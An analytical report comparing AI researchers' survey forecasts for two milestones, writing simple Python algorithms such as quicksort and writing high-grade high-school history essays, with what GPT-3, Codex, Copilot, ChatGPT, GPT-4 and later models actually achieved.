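# AI researchers' forecasts for school essays and simple Python code, compared with GPT-3, Codex and ChatGPT

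## The surveys and how they turn answers into a year

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which machine-learning researchers estimate when AI will reach particular abilities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each wave includes questions about machines that outdo people at everything, along with a list of narrow tasks called milestones. Two of these are writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort (a standard sorting method) and writing a high-school history essay that earns high grades. They are a good test of the forecasts because AI systems came to do both tasks, or something close to them, while the series was still running.

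The company OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. It is a large language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. Codex, from 2021, is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a successor of GPT-3, to the public on 30 November 2022. The researchers surveyed in 2016 answered before any of these systems existed. The 2022 survey came after GPT-3 and Codex but before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey came almost a year after ChatGPT.

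### Who answered

In 2016 the organisers wrote to 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between May and June (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In 2022 they contacted a random half of the authors from the same conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 they widened the pool to six publication venues and offered participants $50. That October, 2,778 people replied, 15% of those with a working email address (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

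With response rates this low, the people who answer may differ from the people who don't. The organisers kept their invitations vague so that strong opinions about AI would not affect who took part. For the 2016 survey, they also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). The sample therefore leans somewhat junior, but this probably matters little, since neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected AI to outperform humans at every task.

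A more serious limit is that only a fraction of the respondents forecast any one milestone. Each person saw four, drawn at random. The 2016 list had 32 milestones, so only 36 people forecast the Python milestone and 42 the essay. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, and each received around 250 estimates.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimate when a task will become feasible, not when somebody will have done it. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016) reproduces the question, which defines a task as feasible once at least one of the best-funded labs could get it working in under a year if it decided to try. The instructions tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to try.

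This makes the relevant date earlier than a reader might expect. If a lab starts work on a task in July 2020 and shows a working system in June 2021, the task was already feasible in July 2020, eleven months before anyone outside the lab saw it done. A first demonstration therefore establishes only the latest date at which the task can have become feasible. The task may have become feasible up to a year earlier, or earlier still if labs could have done it but none tried.

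The definition also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong, because the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that AI can't do the task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Angry Birds, a video game at which researchers in 2016 expected AI to beat the best human players within a few years. By 2022 no system had done so, and it was unclear whether the game was still too hard or no large lab had made the effort. In their own 2019 survey, which drew on a similar population but is not an ESPAI wave, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Outsiders can check whether that has happened, but it is a harder test, so people with the same beliefs should give later dates.

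### Two ways of asking

The organisers put every question about timing in one of two forms and assigned respondents to them at random, half to each. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the respondent says in how many years the task will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent says how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle figure as 25 in one passage, but the question itself has 20.)

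The two forms are logically equivalent, since each picks out three points on the same rising curve of probability against time. But people who are given fixed years have made later forecasts in every wave. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a date gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 40 years. Among respondents asked for a probability at 40 years, the median answer was 30%. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named dates and 34 years away when they named probabilities.

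Nobody knows which framing produces the more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues say so plainly, and combine the two with equal weight.

### From three answers to one year

Under either framing, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a respondent might give the essay a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15, which were the median answers from 2016. To fill in the years between these points, the analysts fit a smooth curve, F(t), for the probability that the task is feasible within t years. They use the gamma distribution, whose curve rises from zero and flattens out towards 100%. Two numbers determine its form, a shape k and a scale θ. A computer finds the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

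For the example, k = 2 and θ = 4 come close. With those values the curve is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/4) · e^(−t/4)

and it gives 9% at 2 years, 52% at 7 and 89% at 15.

Next the analysts average the curves. For each future year they take the mean of all n respondents' probabilities:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The aggregate forecast is the year in which this averaged curve reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues print it in a column headed "median", so it is easy to mistake for the middle respondent's answer, which can be quite different. AI Impacts later clarified that the figure is the midpoint of the averaged curve.

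The raw median is a separate figure: the middle answer to the question about the 50% year among respondents in the fixed-probabilities half. It doesn't use a curve, but it leaves out the fixed-years half of the sample.

### The 2016 forecasts

The aggregate forecast in 2016 was 8.2 years for the Python milestone and 9.6 years for the essay. Counting from the survey's midpoint at the end of May, that means around mid-2024 for the code and the start of 2026 for the essay. The raw medians were in the opposite order, at 10 years for the code (2026) and 7 for the essay (2023).

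| 2016 answers | Python code | History essay |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate forecast | 8.2 years (n=36) | 9.6 years (n=42) |
| Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (medians) | 3, 10, 20 (n=17) | 2, 7, 15 (n=20) |
| Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years (medians) | 50%, 79%, 90% (n=19) | 25%, 50%, 90% (n=22) |
| Averaged curve, 25% to 75% | 2019 to 2036 | 2020 to 2038 |

Zhang and colleagues reprint summaries of the 2016 answers in an appendix, and these agree with the medians that AI Impacts published. The sample sizes also match, since 17 and 19 add up to the 36 Python respondents, and 20 and 22 to the 42 essay respondents. The numbers look sound, but the appendix has some labelling errors. One column heading gives the 2016 answers in years "from 2019", and four captions refer to a 90% year where the columns contain the 75% year.

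The most likely reason the order flips is that the raw median leaves out the fixed-years half of the respondents. That half gave the Python code a 50% chance within ten years but the essay only 25%, and they reached 50% on the essay at 20 years, which is 2036. The other half, also chosen at random, had a midpoint for the essay 13 years earlier. With about twenty people in each group, some of that gap may be luck, but fixed-years questions usually produce later forecasts. Both groups had a midpoint of 10 years for the Python code.

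The aggregate forecast for Python is 8.2 years, earlier than either group's median. Averaging probabilities can produce this result when opinions are skewed. Suppose three people put the chance of success by the eighth year at 95%, 40% and 20%. The average is 52%, already past even odds, although the middle person is still at 40%. Something similar probably happened here. A quarter of the Python respondents who had to name a date put even odds at five years or sooner, and their probabilities would be well above 50% by year eight.

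Individual opinions differed widely on both tasks. In the fixed-probabilities half, estimates of the time until a 50% chance ranged from 1 to 25 years for the code and from 1 to 20 years for the essay. In the fixed-years half, estimates of the chance that the code would be feasible within ten years ranged from 0% to 100%. The averaged curves therefore rise slowly. They reached 25% in early 2019 for Python and early 2020 for the essay, and 75% only in the second half of the 2030s. The 50% year alone does not show this spread. A researcher who held the aggregate view in 2016 should have been only mildly surprised if either task had become feasible in 2020 or 2021.

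### How far the method moves the result

This processing involves choices that the respondents never saw. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* to find out which choices matter. He used the questions on full automation and on four occupations, so his results apply to the milestones only indirectly.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor, often matching two of a respondent's answers and missing the third badly. He then tried curves that pass through all three points exactly, several other standard families, and another way of measuring the fit. The aggregate hardly changed in any of these runs, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

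When Adamczewski replaced the mean of the respondents' probabilities with their median, the aggregate curve changed shape considerably, starting lower and finishing higher. This indicates more confidence about when the event would come, but the 50% year for full automation stayed about the same. He recommends the median, but with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

The 50% year for the Python milestone depends on how the answers are averaged. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different kind of median. They took the median of all the respondents' shape parameters and, separately, the median of all their scale parameters, and drew a single gamma curve from the two. They cite evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. It moved the 50% year for the Python code from 2024.7 to 2031.4, but the year for the essay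 only from 2026.0 to 2025.3.

There is reason to distrust the 2031 figure. The average date under a gamma curve is the shape multiplied by the scale, but multiplying a typical shape by a typical scale need not give a date that any typical respondent had in mind. Both halves of the 2016 sample had their Python midpoint at 10 years, or 2026, well before 2031. The direction in which opinion appears to have moved after 2016 also depends on the method. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the Python milestone again in 2019, the 50% year was about three years later than in the 2016 survey if one averages probabilities, and about three years earlier if one takes the median shape and scale.

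The 2016 survey has a few dozen answers per task, too few to show which of the two milestones researchers expected first, and a difference of two or three years between forecasts may come entirely from the method used to turn answers into a year. This report compares the three survey waves by their aggregate forecasts, which are available for all three, and from here on any forecast year without a label is an aggregate forecast. Raw medians are labeled and appear mainly for 2016, where using them changes how early or late the researchers' forecasts were.

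## The Python milestone: code for simple algorithms such as quicksort

Summaries of the survey usually shorten this milestone to a few words about Python and quicksort, which leaves out its hardest condition. The full wording, which AI Impacts reproduces, requires a system to write concise, efficient, human-readable Python for simple algorithms like quicksort. The system must produce code that sorts lists, not just sort them itself. It can work only from a specification of what counts as a sorted list and "several examples of lists ...". Whether AI has reached the milestone depends mostly on how literally one takes the requirement to work from such examples.

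### What the system would have to work out

Quicksort works by splitting a list again and again. It picks one number, called the pivot, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then treats each side in the same way until no piece has more than one number. If the pivot is always the first number, the list 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 goes through these stages:

```
[3, 5, 1, 4, 2]
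[1, 2]  3  [5, 4]
1  [2]  3  [4]  5
1   2   3   4   5
```

The survey has no sample of its own, but the organisers presumably had a record like this in mind when they wrote of lists "undergoing" sorting. The specification could consist of two rules: the output contains the same numbers as the input, and no number comes before a smaller one. From this material the system should arrive at something like the following:

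```
def quicksort(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return xs
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x <= pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

The word "efficient" in the milestone matters too. Quicksort makes about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million randomly ordered numbers. A program that compared every number with every other would make about 500 billion.

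The intermediate stages matter because the first and last lines alone don't reveal the method. Bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, also turns 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. So does a program that ignores its input and always prints the numbers from 1 to 5. According to *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), the basic difficulty of the field is that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs on new inputs. The stages rule out many of these programs, but the system still has to infer that the pivot comes first and that the same rule applies again to each piece.

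### Why this looked hard in 2016

Software that writes programs from examples already existed in 2016, and millions of people had it on their computers. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, takes a few cells that a user has reformatted and writes a small program to reformat the rest. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, explain that designers of such systems invent a small special-purpose language with only restricted kinds of loop, which leaves few enough possible programs to search. FlashFill's language is for cutting up and joining pieces of text. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) also describes hand-made languages as the usual approach in early work. Python has no such restrictions, so the number of candidate programs grows very quickly with their length.

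Neural networks offered another approach, but they could at best imitate sorting. The 2016 survey had a separate milestone for a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any in its training data. The organisers noted that one design, the Neural Turing Machine, had failed at this, and that another, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, had succeeded only after training on step-by-step records that revealed much of the solution. Neither produced code that a person could read. Grace and colleagues report that respondents put the sorting milestone 6.2 years away and the Python milestone 8.2 years away. Respondents seem to have regarded writing the code as somewhat harder than learning to sort, though with 44 answers for sorting and 36 for Python, the gap could be due to chance.

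### GPT-3 and Codex

Language models learned to write Python in a way that was not anticipated in the question. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, some of which contained code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the team's first experiments, GPT-3 could write simple programs from docstrings, the short English descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. The researchers call this ability rudimentary, but nobody had trained GPT-3 to program, and the result made them wonder what a model trained to do so could achieve.

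OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models further on Python code. In May 2020 its team collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or otherwise unsuitable, which left 159 gigabytes for training. The largest Codex model in OpenAI's paper has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

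To test Codex, its developers wrote 164 programming problems by hand, called HumanEval. They wrote new problems because GitHub already contained solutions to many of those on the web. Each problem provides a function's name, inputs and docstring, and the model has to write the code. Problems have an average of 7.7 automated tests each, and the code must pass all of them to count as correct.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program once and a faulty one the next time. Chen and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They generate n = 200 programs for each problem, count the number c that pass, and average this quantity over all the problems:

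pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs are faulty. Suppose 2 of the 200 programs for a problem are correct. A single program chosen at random has a 1% chance of being correct, but a random batch of 100 contains a correct program with probability 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 75%.

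| Share of HumanEval solved | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-J is an openly available model whose training text included 8% code from GitHub. Codex-S is Codex after further training on self-contained functions that were known to work. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for GPT-J (11.4%) and for Codex with 100 attempts (70.2%). The zero for GPT-3 comes from a GPT model with 12 billion parameters, the same size as Codex, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion. Still, the comparison between models of equal size makes it fairly clear that training on code made the difference.

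A success rate of 29% is low for problems that Chen and colleagues compare to simple interview questions. They thought a strong student would do better after one introductory course. They also found that Codex did worse on longer instructions. When a docstring chained together simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then deleting every third character, each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three.

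The milestone concerns what a lab could get working, and for sorting the 100-attempt column is the better guide. Usually somebody has to write tests to find the one good program in a hundred, but in the survey's task the specification already provides a test. A lab could run all hundred programs on random lists and keep one whose output is always in order. Bubble sort would also pass, so this check would not cover the whole task.

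### Quicksort itself

GitHub released Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on a version of Codex, in June 2021 (*GitHub Copilot*, a 2024 evaluation of the tool). At first it was a preview for a limited group, but from June 2022 any developer could subscribe.

Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, tested Copilot on eight sorting algorithms, including quicksort, the milestone's own example. They described each algorithm in their own words so that Copilot could not just match a textbook passage. They made three requests for each algorithm and three more a month later, collecting up to ten suggestions per request. A suggestion had to pass the tests and use the algorithm described, so a program that called Python's built-in sorting function did not count.

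In both rounds, one quicksort suggestion in six was correct. The paper prints a correct one, a short recursive function much like the code above, and an incorrect one, which divides the list into odd and even positions, sorts each half with the built-in function and joins them. The incorrect program happens to sort 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 correctly, but it returns the list 2, 1 unchanged. Results for other algorithms were erratic. For bubble sort, every suggestion was correct in the first round and none was in the second.

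A success rate of one in six is poor for someone who wants to rely on the tool, but it's enough to show feasibility, because anyone can test the suggestions and discard the failures. So by mid-2022 at the latest, a commercial product could write correct and readable quicksort in Python when asked in English.

### Whether Codex counts

The milestone was met in 2021 on a loose reading, which requires only that AI can do the task as people ordinarily understand it. Scott Alexander gives that year in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), a magazine essay that grades all 32 milestones. He offers no argument for this item and calls such dating "hard and subjective", but Codex and Copilot both appeared that year. The date may even be slightly late under the survey's definition of feasible, since OpenAI was already collecting Codex's training data in May 2020.

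Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts reportedly took the opposite view, that language models don't count for this milestone because the question specified how the system had to do the task, including the type of neural network. But the Python item doesn't specify a type of network. Only the neighbouring item, about learning to sort, mentions a specific design, the Neural GPU, and it does so only as a comparison. The Python item does restrict the information given to the system, and on that point he has a good case. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues gave Copilot an English description of quicksort, which is not one of the two inputs the survey allows. Codex was also trained on code from 54 million projects, which must have included quicksort many times, so it could recall the algorithm, while the question seems to require a system that works it out.

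The dispute then depends on whether "given only" limits what the system sees when it does the task, or everything it has ever learned from. The other milestones give some support to both readings. The StarCraft item is for a system that beats the best players "given a video of the screen", and nobody would take that to rule out practice beforehand. The Go item, where the organisers did want to limit practice, refers explicitly to training. But an item about translating a new language from subtitled films also uses "given only", and adds that the system may have training data for other languages. An item about recognising objects includes a similar permission, while the Python item does not.

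The restriction can't rule out all prior knowledge of Python, because nobody could learn the language from a definition of sorted lists and a few worked examples. In practice, the system must get that knowledge from training on code. On the strictest sensible reading, the system knows Python but has never seen quicksort, and works it out from the examples. Codex did not reach the milestone on this reading, which requires the system to satisfy every condition in the wording.

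Under a middle position, a lab could train on anything, including quicksort, but the finished system would be given only the specification and the worked examples. Codex as released did not work that way, but OpenAI could probably have built such a version in 2021. To make Codex-S, the team had already recorded the inputs and outputs of running functions in open-source projects and turned about 40,000 of those functions into training problems. Training a model to produce code from such records would have been a modest further step. This is an inference from the data OpenAI already had, and no experiment from that year confirms it.

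### Programs from examples alone

Later research has tested the skill that the strict reading demands, or something close to it. Li and Ellis asked models to write programs from inputs and outputs, with no English description. Some of their tasks were functions on lists of numbers that involve operations such as filtering and sorting. Models with only general training, including GPT-4, did badly. This supports Stein-Perlman's side of the argument, since it suggests that code models had been relying on English descriptions.

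Li and Ellis then took an open model for code and trained it further on synthetic problems generated from 50 list problems. On list problems, it outperformed GPT-4 and the best of the older search-based systems. It almost never succeeded at the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of tries, but wrong attempts could be discarded by checking them against the examples. On text-editing problems, its accuracy fell from 76% to 59% when its training problems came from a different and easier collection. So by 2024 a university group could generate Python programs from examples alone, provided that the problems resembled ones the model had been trained on.

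*CodeARC* (2025) made the test more interactive. A model has to reconstruct one of 1,114 hidden functions and can see what the function returns for inputs the model chooses. When the model proposes a program, a checker looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ. In one case, the model's first program handled all the examples but failed on a list with unusual elements. The model identified the cause from the error message, and its second program was correct.

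Chan and Cotterell's November 2026 paper reports the latest progress on this test. Their method uses a language model to propose many programs and weights each by its plausibility according to the model. It groups programs that behave alike on a sample of inputs, then requests the correct output for the input that should eliminate the most candidates. For instance, the list 2, 2, 1 separates programs that keep repeated numbers from those that drop them, while the list 3, 1 does not. The method stops when one group has more than half the total weight. It raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples, although not every model tested showed these gains.

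Their analysis also shows why it matters so much whether a model has seen quicksort before. Let p be the weight that the model gives to the right behaviour at the start, and suppose that each answer eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The number of questions T is then limited by

T ≤ ⌊log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. An algorithm that starts with a weight of 1 in 10 takes at most three questions, and one that starts at 1 in 1,000 takes up to nine. (The method can still settle on a wrong program if that program started with more weight and fits all the answers.) Quicksort is in countless textbooks and code collections, so a current model should need very little evidence to recognise it. Its success would not tell us whether it could recover an algorithm it had never met.

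None of these experiments exactly matches the survey's task. They use inputs and outputs, while the survey also provides the intermediate stages, which make the task easier. They also use models that had already been trained on a lot of public code. A direct test would remove quicksort from the training data, show the model a few lists going through the stages above, and examine the code it writes. Without such a test, the strict version of the milestone remains unproven, though it would be rash to conclude that models can't meet it.

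### The 2016 forecasts against a 2021 date

On a loose reading of the milestone, researchers in 2016 expected it too late. Their aggregate forecast was mid-2024, three years after Codex and Copilot arrived. Alexander compares 2021 with the raw median, 2026, which makes the error five years. Neither error is large given how unsure the respondents were. Their averaged curve put the probability of reaching the milestone by mid-2021 at between 35% and 40%.

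On the strict reading, the same forecast would be too early, because mid-2024 passed without a public demonstration. But no large lab has had much reason to train a model on data with quicksort removed, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against the forecast. It is also unclear how many of the 36 respondents had the strict version in mind. They were estimating dates for several unrelated tasks in one sitting, and some may have paid little attention to the two lines about what the system is given.

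## The essay milestone: a high-school history essay with high grades

Grace and colleagues asked when AI could write an essay for a high-school history class that "would receive high grades ...". Their sample question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" A good student might explain that whale oil lubricated machines and lit workshops, then weigh its importance against that of coal and iron.

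The essay has to earn high marks from a teacher and pass plagiarism detection software. The wording doesn't specify a length, year group or letter grade. An A clearly counts as a high grade, but whether a B does is arguable. Nobody has to hand the essay in, because the wording requires only that it "would" get high marks.

The 2017 paper's abstract describes a different test, in which AI outperforms humans at writing high-school essays. An essay can be better than the average student's and still get a B, so the evidence below may meet the abstract's test but not the one in the question respondents answered.

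### GPT-3's marks

TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) describes an early trial by EduRef, an education website. EduRef hired professors to set assignments in US history, research methods, creative writing and law. GPT-3 and a group of undergraduates and recent graduates did the assignments, and the professors marked the papers without knowing who had written them. GPT-3 got a B-minus for a history essay on American exceptionalism, while two students got a B and a C-plus for theirs. GPT-3 also got a B-minus in law and a C in research methods, but failed creative writing.

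The project manager, Sam Larson, used GPT-3 to generate two history papers and kept the one that looked more like an essay. In most of these pairs, the other draft only restated or padded out the prompt. EduRef also edited for length and repetition, but left the facts and grammar unchanged. Choosing between drafts fits the survey's definition of "feasible", because a lab could do the same. The human editing is harder to reconcile with that definition, though a lab could probably have automated some of it.

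A high-school teacher might have marked the essay more generously than a professor. Still, a single B-minus is weak evidence. GPT-3 was probably close to the milestone in early 2021, but no one had shown that it could get high grades.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Teachers started testing ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and their verdicts varied. Marketplace's *ChatGPT can write English essays … quite well* (2022) reports that a high-school teacher in Berkeley gave it writing prompts from his class and found the results "on target". For *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), an article in the school newspaper Harker Aquila, the history teacher James Tate assessed ChatGPT's answer to a question from Advanced Placement (AP) US History, a college-level course for high-school students. He passed it, noting that much of the content was correct but the order was odd.

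The secondary-school teacher who writes the blog The Tides of History (2023) was less impressed. ChatGPT's essay on the sinking of the Japanese battleship Yamato was grammatical, but the teacher thought it formulaic, short on detail and inaccurate in places. It listed three online references but cited none of them in the text. ChatGPT produced 498 words when the teacher requested 5,000 on another subject.

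These examples are single essays. Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don’t Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it* describes a larger trial from early 2023 of 27 ChatGPT essays, three for each grade from 4 to 12. Human graders from a commercial service marked them using Tennessee state rubrics. ChatGPT passed every assignment, but in the upper grades it was "a solid B or C student". Its language was strong, but its ideas were less well developed, and some claims were unsupported and a few were false. Five essays received the lowest mark, a D+, all on questions about long works of literature. The assignments came from an English curriculum, so history essays might have done better or worse.

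The largest comparison with student work is by Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*. They took 90 topics from an online forum where high-school students get feedback on their English writing. Each topic had one essay by a student, one by ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and one by ChatGPT running GPT-4, both in their March 2023 versions. In all, 111 German secondary-school teachers rated the 270 essays on seven criteria, from 0 (worst) to 6 (best), without being told which were AI-generated. The table gives average ratings for four of the criteria and overall.

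| Average rating (0 to 6) | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

The students' overall ratings have a standard deviation of 1.26. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the average GPT-3.5 essay would rank above about 70% of them and the average GPT-4 essay above nearly 80%. Both are better than a typical student's essay but would not obviously earn an A. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because the students were not native English speakers and the models' biggest lead was in language. The topics were also general, such as whether schools should teach pupils to cooperate or compete. Herbold and colleagues point out that such essays depend little on factual accuracy,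 which a history teacher would care about.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes results for the AP exams in US History and World History, which have a top score of 5. GPT-3.5 got 4 in both. GPT-4 got 5 in US History, a score that only about the top 11% of candidates reach, and 4 in World History. One or two contractors with experience of grading such essays marked the written answers. OpenAI generated each answer only once, but first showed the model a good sample essay from a different exam.

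These scores are limited evidence about essays because they combine written answers with multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI did not publish the parts separately. GPT-4 scored 5 in US History, but only 4, the same as GPT-3.5, when OpenAI did not give it the images in the multiple-choice part. Both of GPT-4's scores used the same written answers, so the extra point seems to come from the multiple-choice part. On the two AP English exams, which also include essays, both models scored only 2.

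Better evidence that GPT-4 can get high grades comes from Harvard. In the summer of 2023, a student who had just finished her first year there asked seven professors and teaching assistants to grade essays GPT-4 had written for Harvard courses. Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard* reports three As, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass. Harvard is known for generous grading, but these were college assignments, and a system that gets mostly As on them should be able to do well in a high-school class.

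### Current models

By 2026, marks for AI-written history essays had reached the top of the scale. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the history paper of the *Matura*, Poland's school-leaving exam. The paper ends with an essay of at least 600 words, worth 15 points. Each model wrote three essays on each of the nine topics set from 2023 to 2025, 216 in total. The team scored them by the official rules, and an experienced *Matura* examiner checked the results.

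Seven of the models averaged between 14.4 and 15 points in every year. The weakest was the oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, which averaged about 13.5, or 90%. Human candidates averaged 44% on the exam as a whole. The exam papers and model answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But this exposure could not plausibly turn a model that writes poor essays into one that gets 15 out of 15 on nine topics.

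Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking rewards fluent writing more than historical thinking, and they don't take these marks as proof that the models reason well about history. Some topics state a claim that a good candidate should dispute, for example that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the 17th century. GPT-5.4 agreed with the claim in two thirds of its essays on such topics. Across all the models, essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points and those that took the right side averaged 14.69. This is a fair criticism of the exam, but the milestone requires only high grades.

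Some other recent evidence is much weaker than it looks. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 both wrote and marked 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam, and it gave 19 of them full marks. It also gave real students an average of 18.2 points out of 27, while human markers gave them 13.95.

### The dispute of early 2023

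In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 forecasts and judged this milestone unmet. He cited a high-school teacher who had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. He also cited a university essay, assembled from selected ChatGPT passages, that had passed with a mark of 53. He reasoned that if ChatGPT could get high marks, someone would already have handed in one of its essays and talked about it publicly.

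Scott Alexander was surprised, because he saw school essays as a central use of ChatGPT and of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. He seems to have accepted Levermore's view of ChatGPT after some discussion, but then argued that Bing was good enough. Levermore agreed about Bing but kept his verdict because Microsoft had released it after his cut-off.

This exchange probably explains why Alexander's article gives two dates for AI writing high-school essays. He writes at the start that AI began doing this "last year", meaning 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but his table dates the essay milestone to 2023, the year of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4. The same table gives 2022 for several question-answering milestones, so he apparently thought ChatGPT had met those but not the essay milestone.

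Later tests partly support Levermore on ChatGPT as first released. Two essays and one teacher were little evidence, but Education Next's graders also gave ChatGPT Bs and Cs at high-school level. His argument from silence held up for only a few months, until the Harvard grades appeared. By 2026 there were signs that AI was earning high grades in ordinary coursework too. In Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026), the Berkeley professor Igor Chirikov describes grades at a Texas research university between 2018 and 2025 and says that a former C student is "now an A student". Those students may have edited what the AI wrote, so their grades don't measure the AI alone.

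A bigger problem with Levermore's verdict is that he counted only what labs had shown in public, not everything feasible by the survey's definition. OpenAI mentions testing a version of GPT-4 dated 16 December 2022 on a biology exam, so it already had a working GPT-4 when Levermore made his judgement. If GPT-4 could write essays that deserved high grades, the task was feasible by the end of 2022. Alexander's date of 2023 is reasonable for the first public system that clearly wrote such essays, but slightly late by the survey's definition.

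### Why new text passes a check for copying

A plagiarism detector compares an essay with web pages, publications and often earlier student papers, and highlights matching runs of words. A language model generates text one word at a time, selecting each from several likely options, so its sentences normally soon differ from any existing text. If each word had an 80% chance of matching a particular source, the chance of reproducing a 20-word sentence from that source would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Famous passages are an exception because a model may have memorised them, but a history essay can quote those openly.

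Education Next gives a similar explanation, that ChatGPT's output is untraceable because no public website stores it. This claim is inferred from how the software works, and the trial did not include checking the 27 essays with a plagiarism detector. The article also says ChatGPT gives different answers when several people enter the same prompt, which is not always true. The teacher at The Tides of History asked ChatGPT for two essays of different lengths about Donald Crowhurst, an amateur sailor who faked his position in a round-the-world race. Nearly all of the 498-word essay reappears in the 619-word one, where it makes up about 80% of the text.

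If two students had submitted those essays, a detector that keeps student papers would have caught the second but not the first. The overlap may have arisen because the teacher requested both essays in one conversation, with the first still available to the model. In January 2023, Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism detector, was still being tested to see whether it could be adapted to spot AI writing, so checking for copying was evidently not a reliable way to detect it. ChatGPT therefore very probably met the plagiarism condition as respondents would have understood it in 2016, and GPT-3 probably did too.

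### Whether AI-text detectors should count

Schools now also use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote an essay. One of the first was GPTZero, which the Princeton student Edward Tian built soon after ChatGPT came out. It relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

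perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

If every word had a probability of one in six, the perplexity would be 6. Human writing tends to score higher because people make more surprising choices and their sentences vary more in predictability. GPTZero gave ChatGPT's Yamato essay a perplexity of 6 and part of the teacher's article on the same battle 26, and it classified both correctly.

Software is much better than teachers at telling AI-written essays from human ones. Waltzer et al. (2023) showed 69 high-school teachers and 140 students pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The teachers identified ChatGPT's essay about 70% of the time and the students 62%, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*. In *ArguGPT* (2023), 43 English instructors identified 62% of essays correctly in a first round and 68% in a second, after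 seeing the answers to the first. A program trained on the same kind of essay was right more than 99% of the time.

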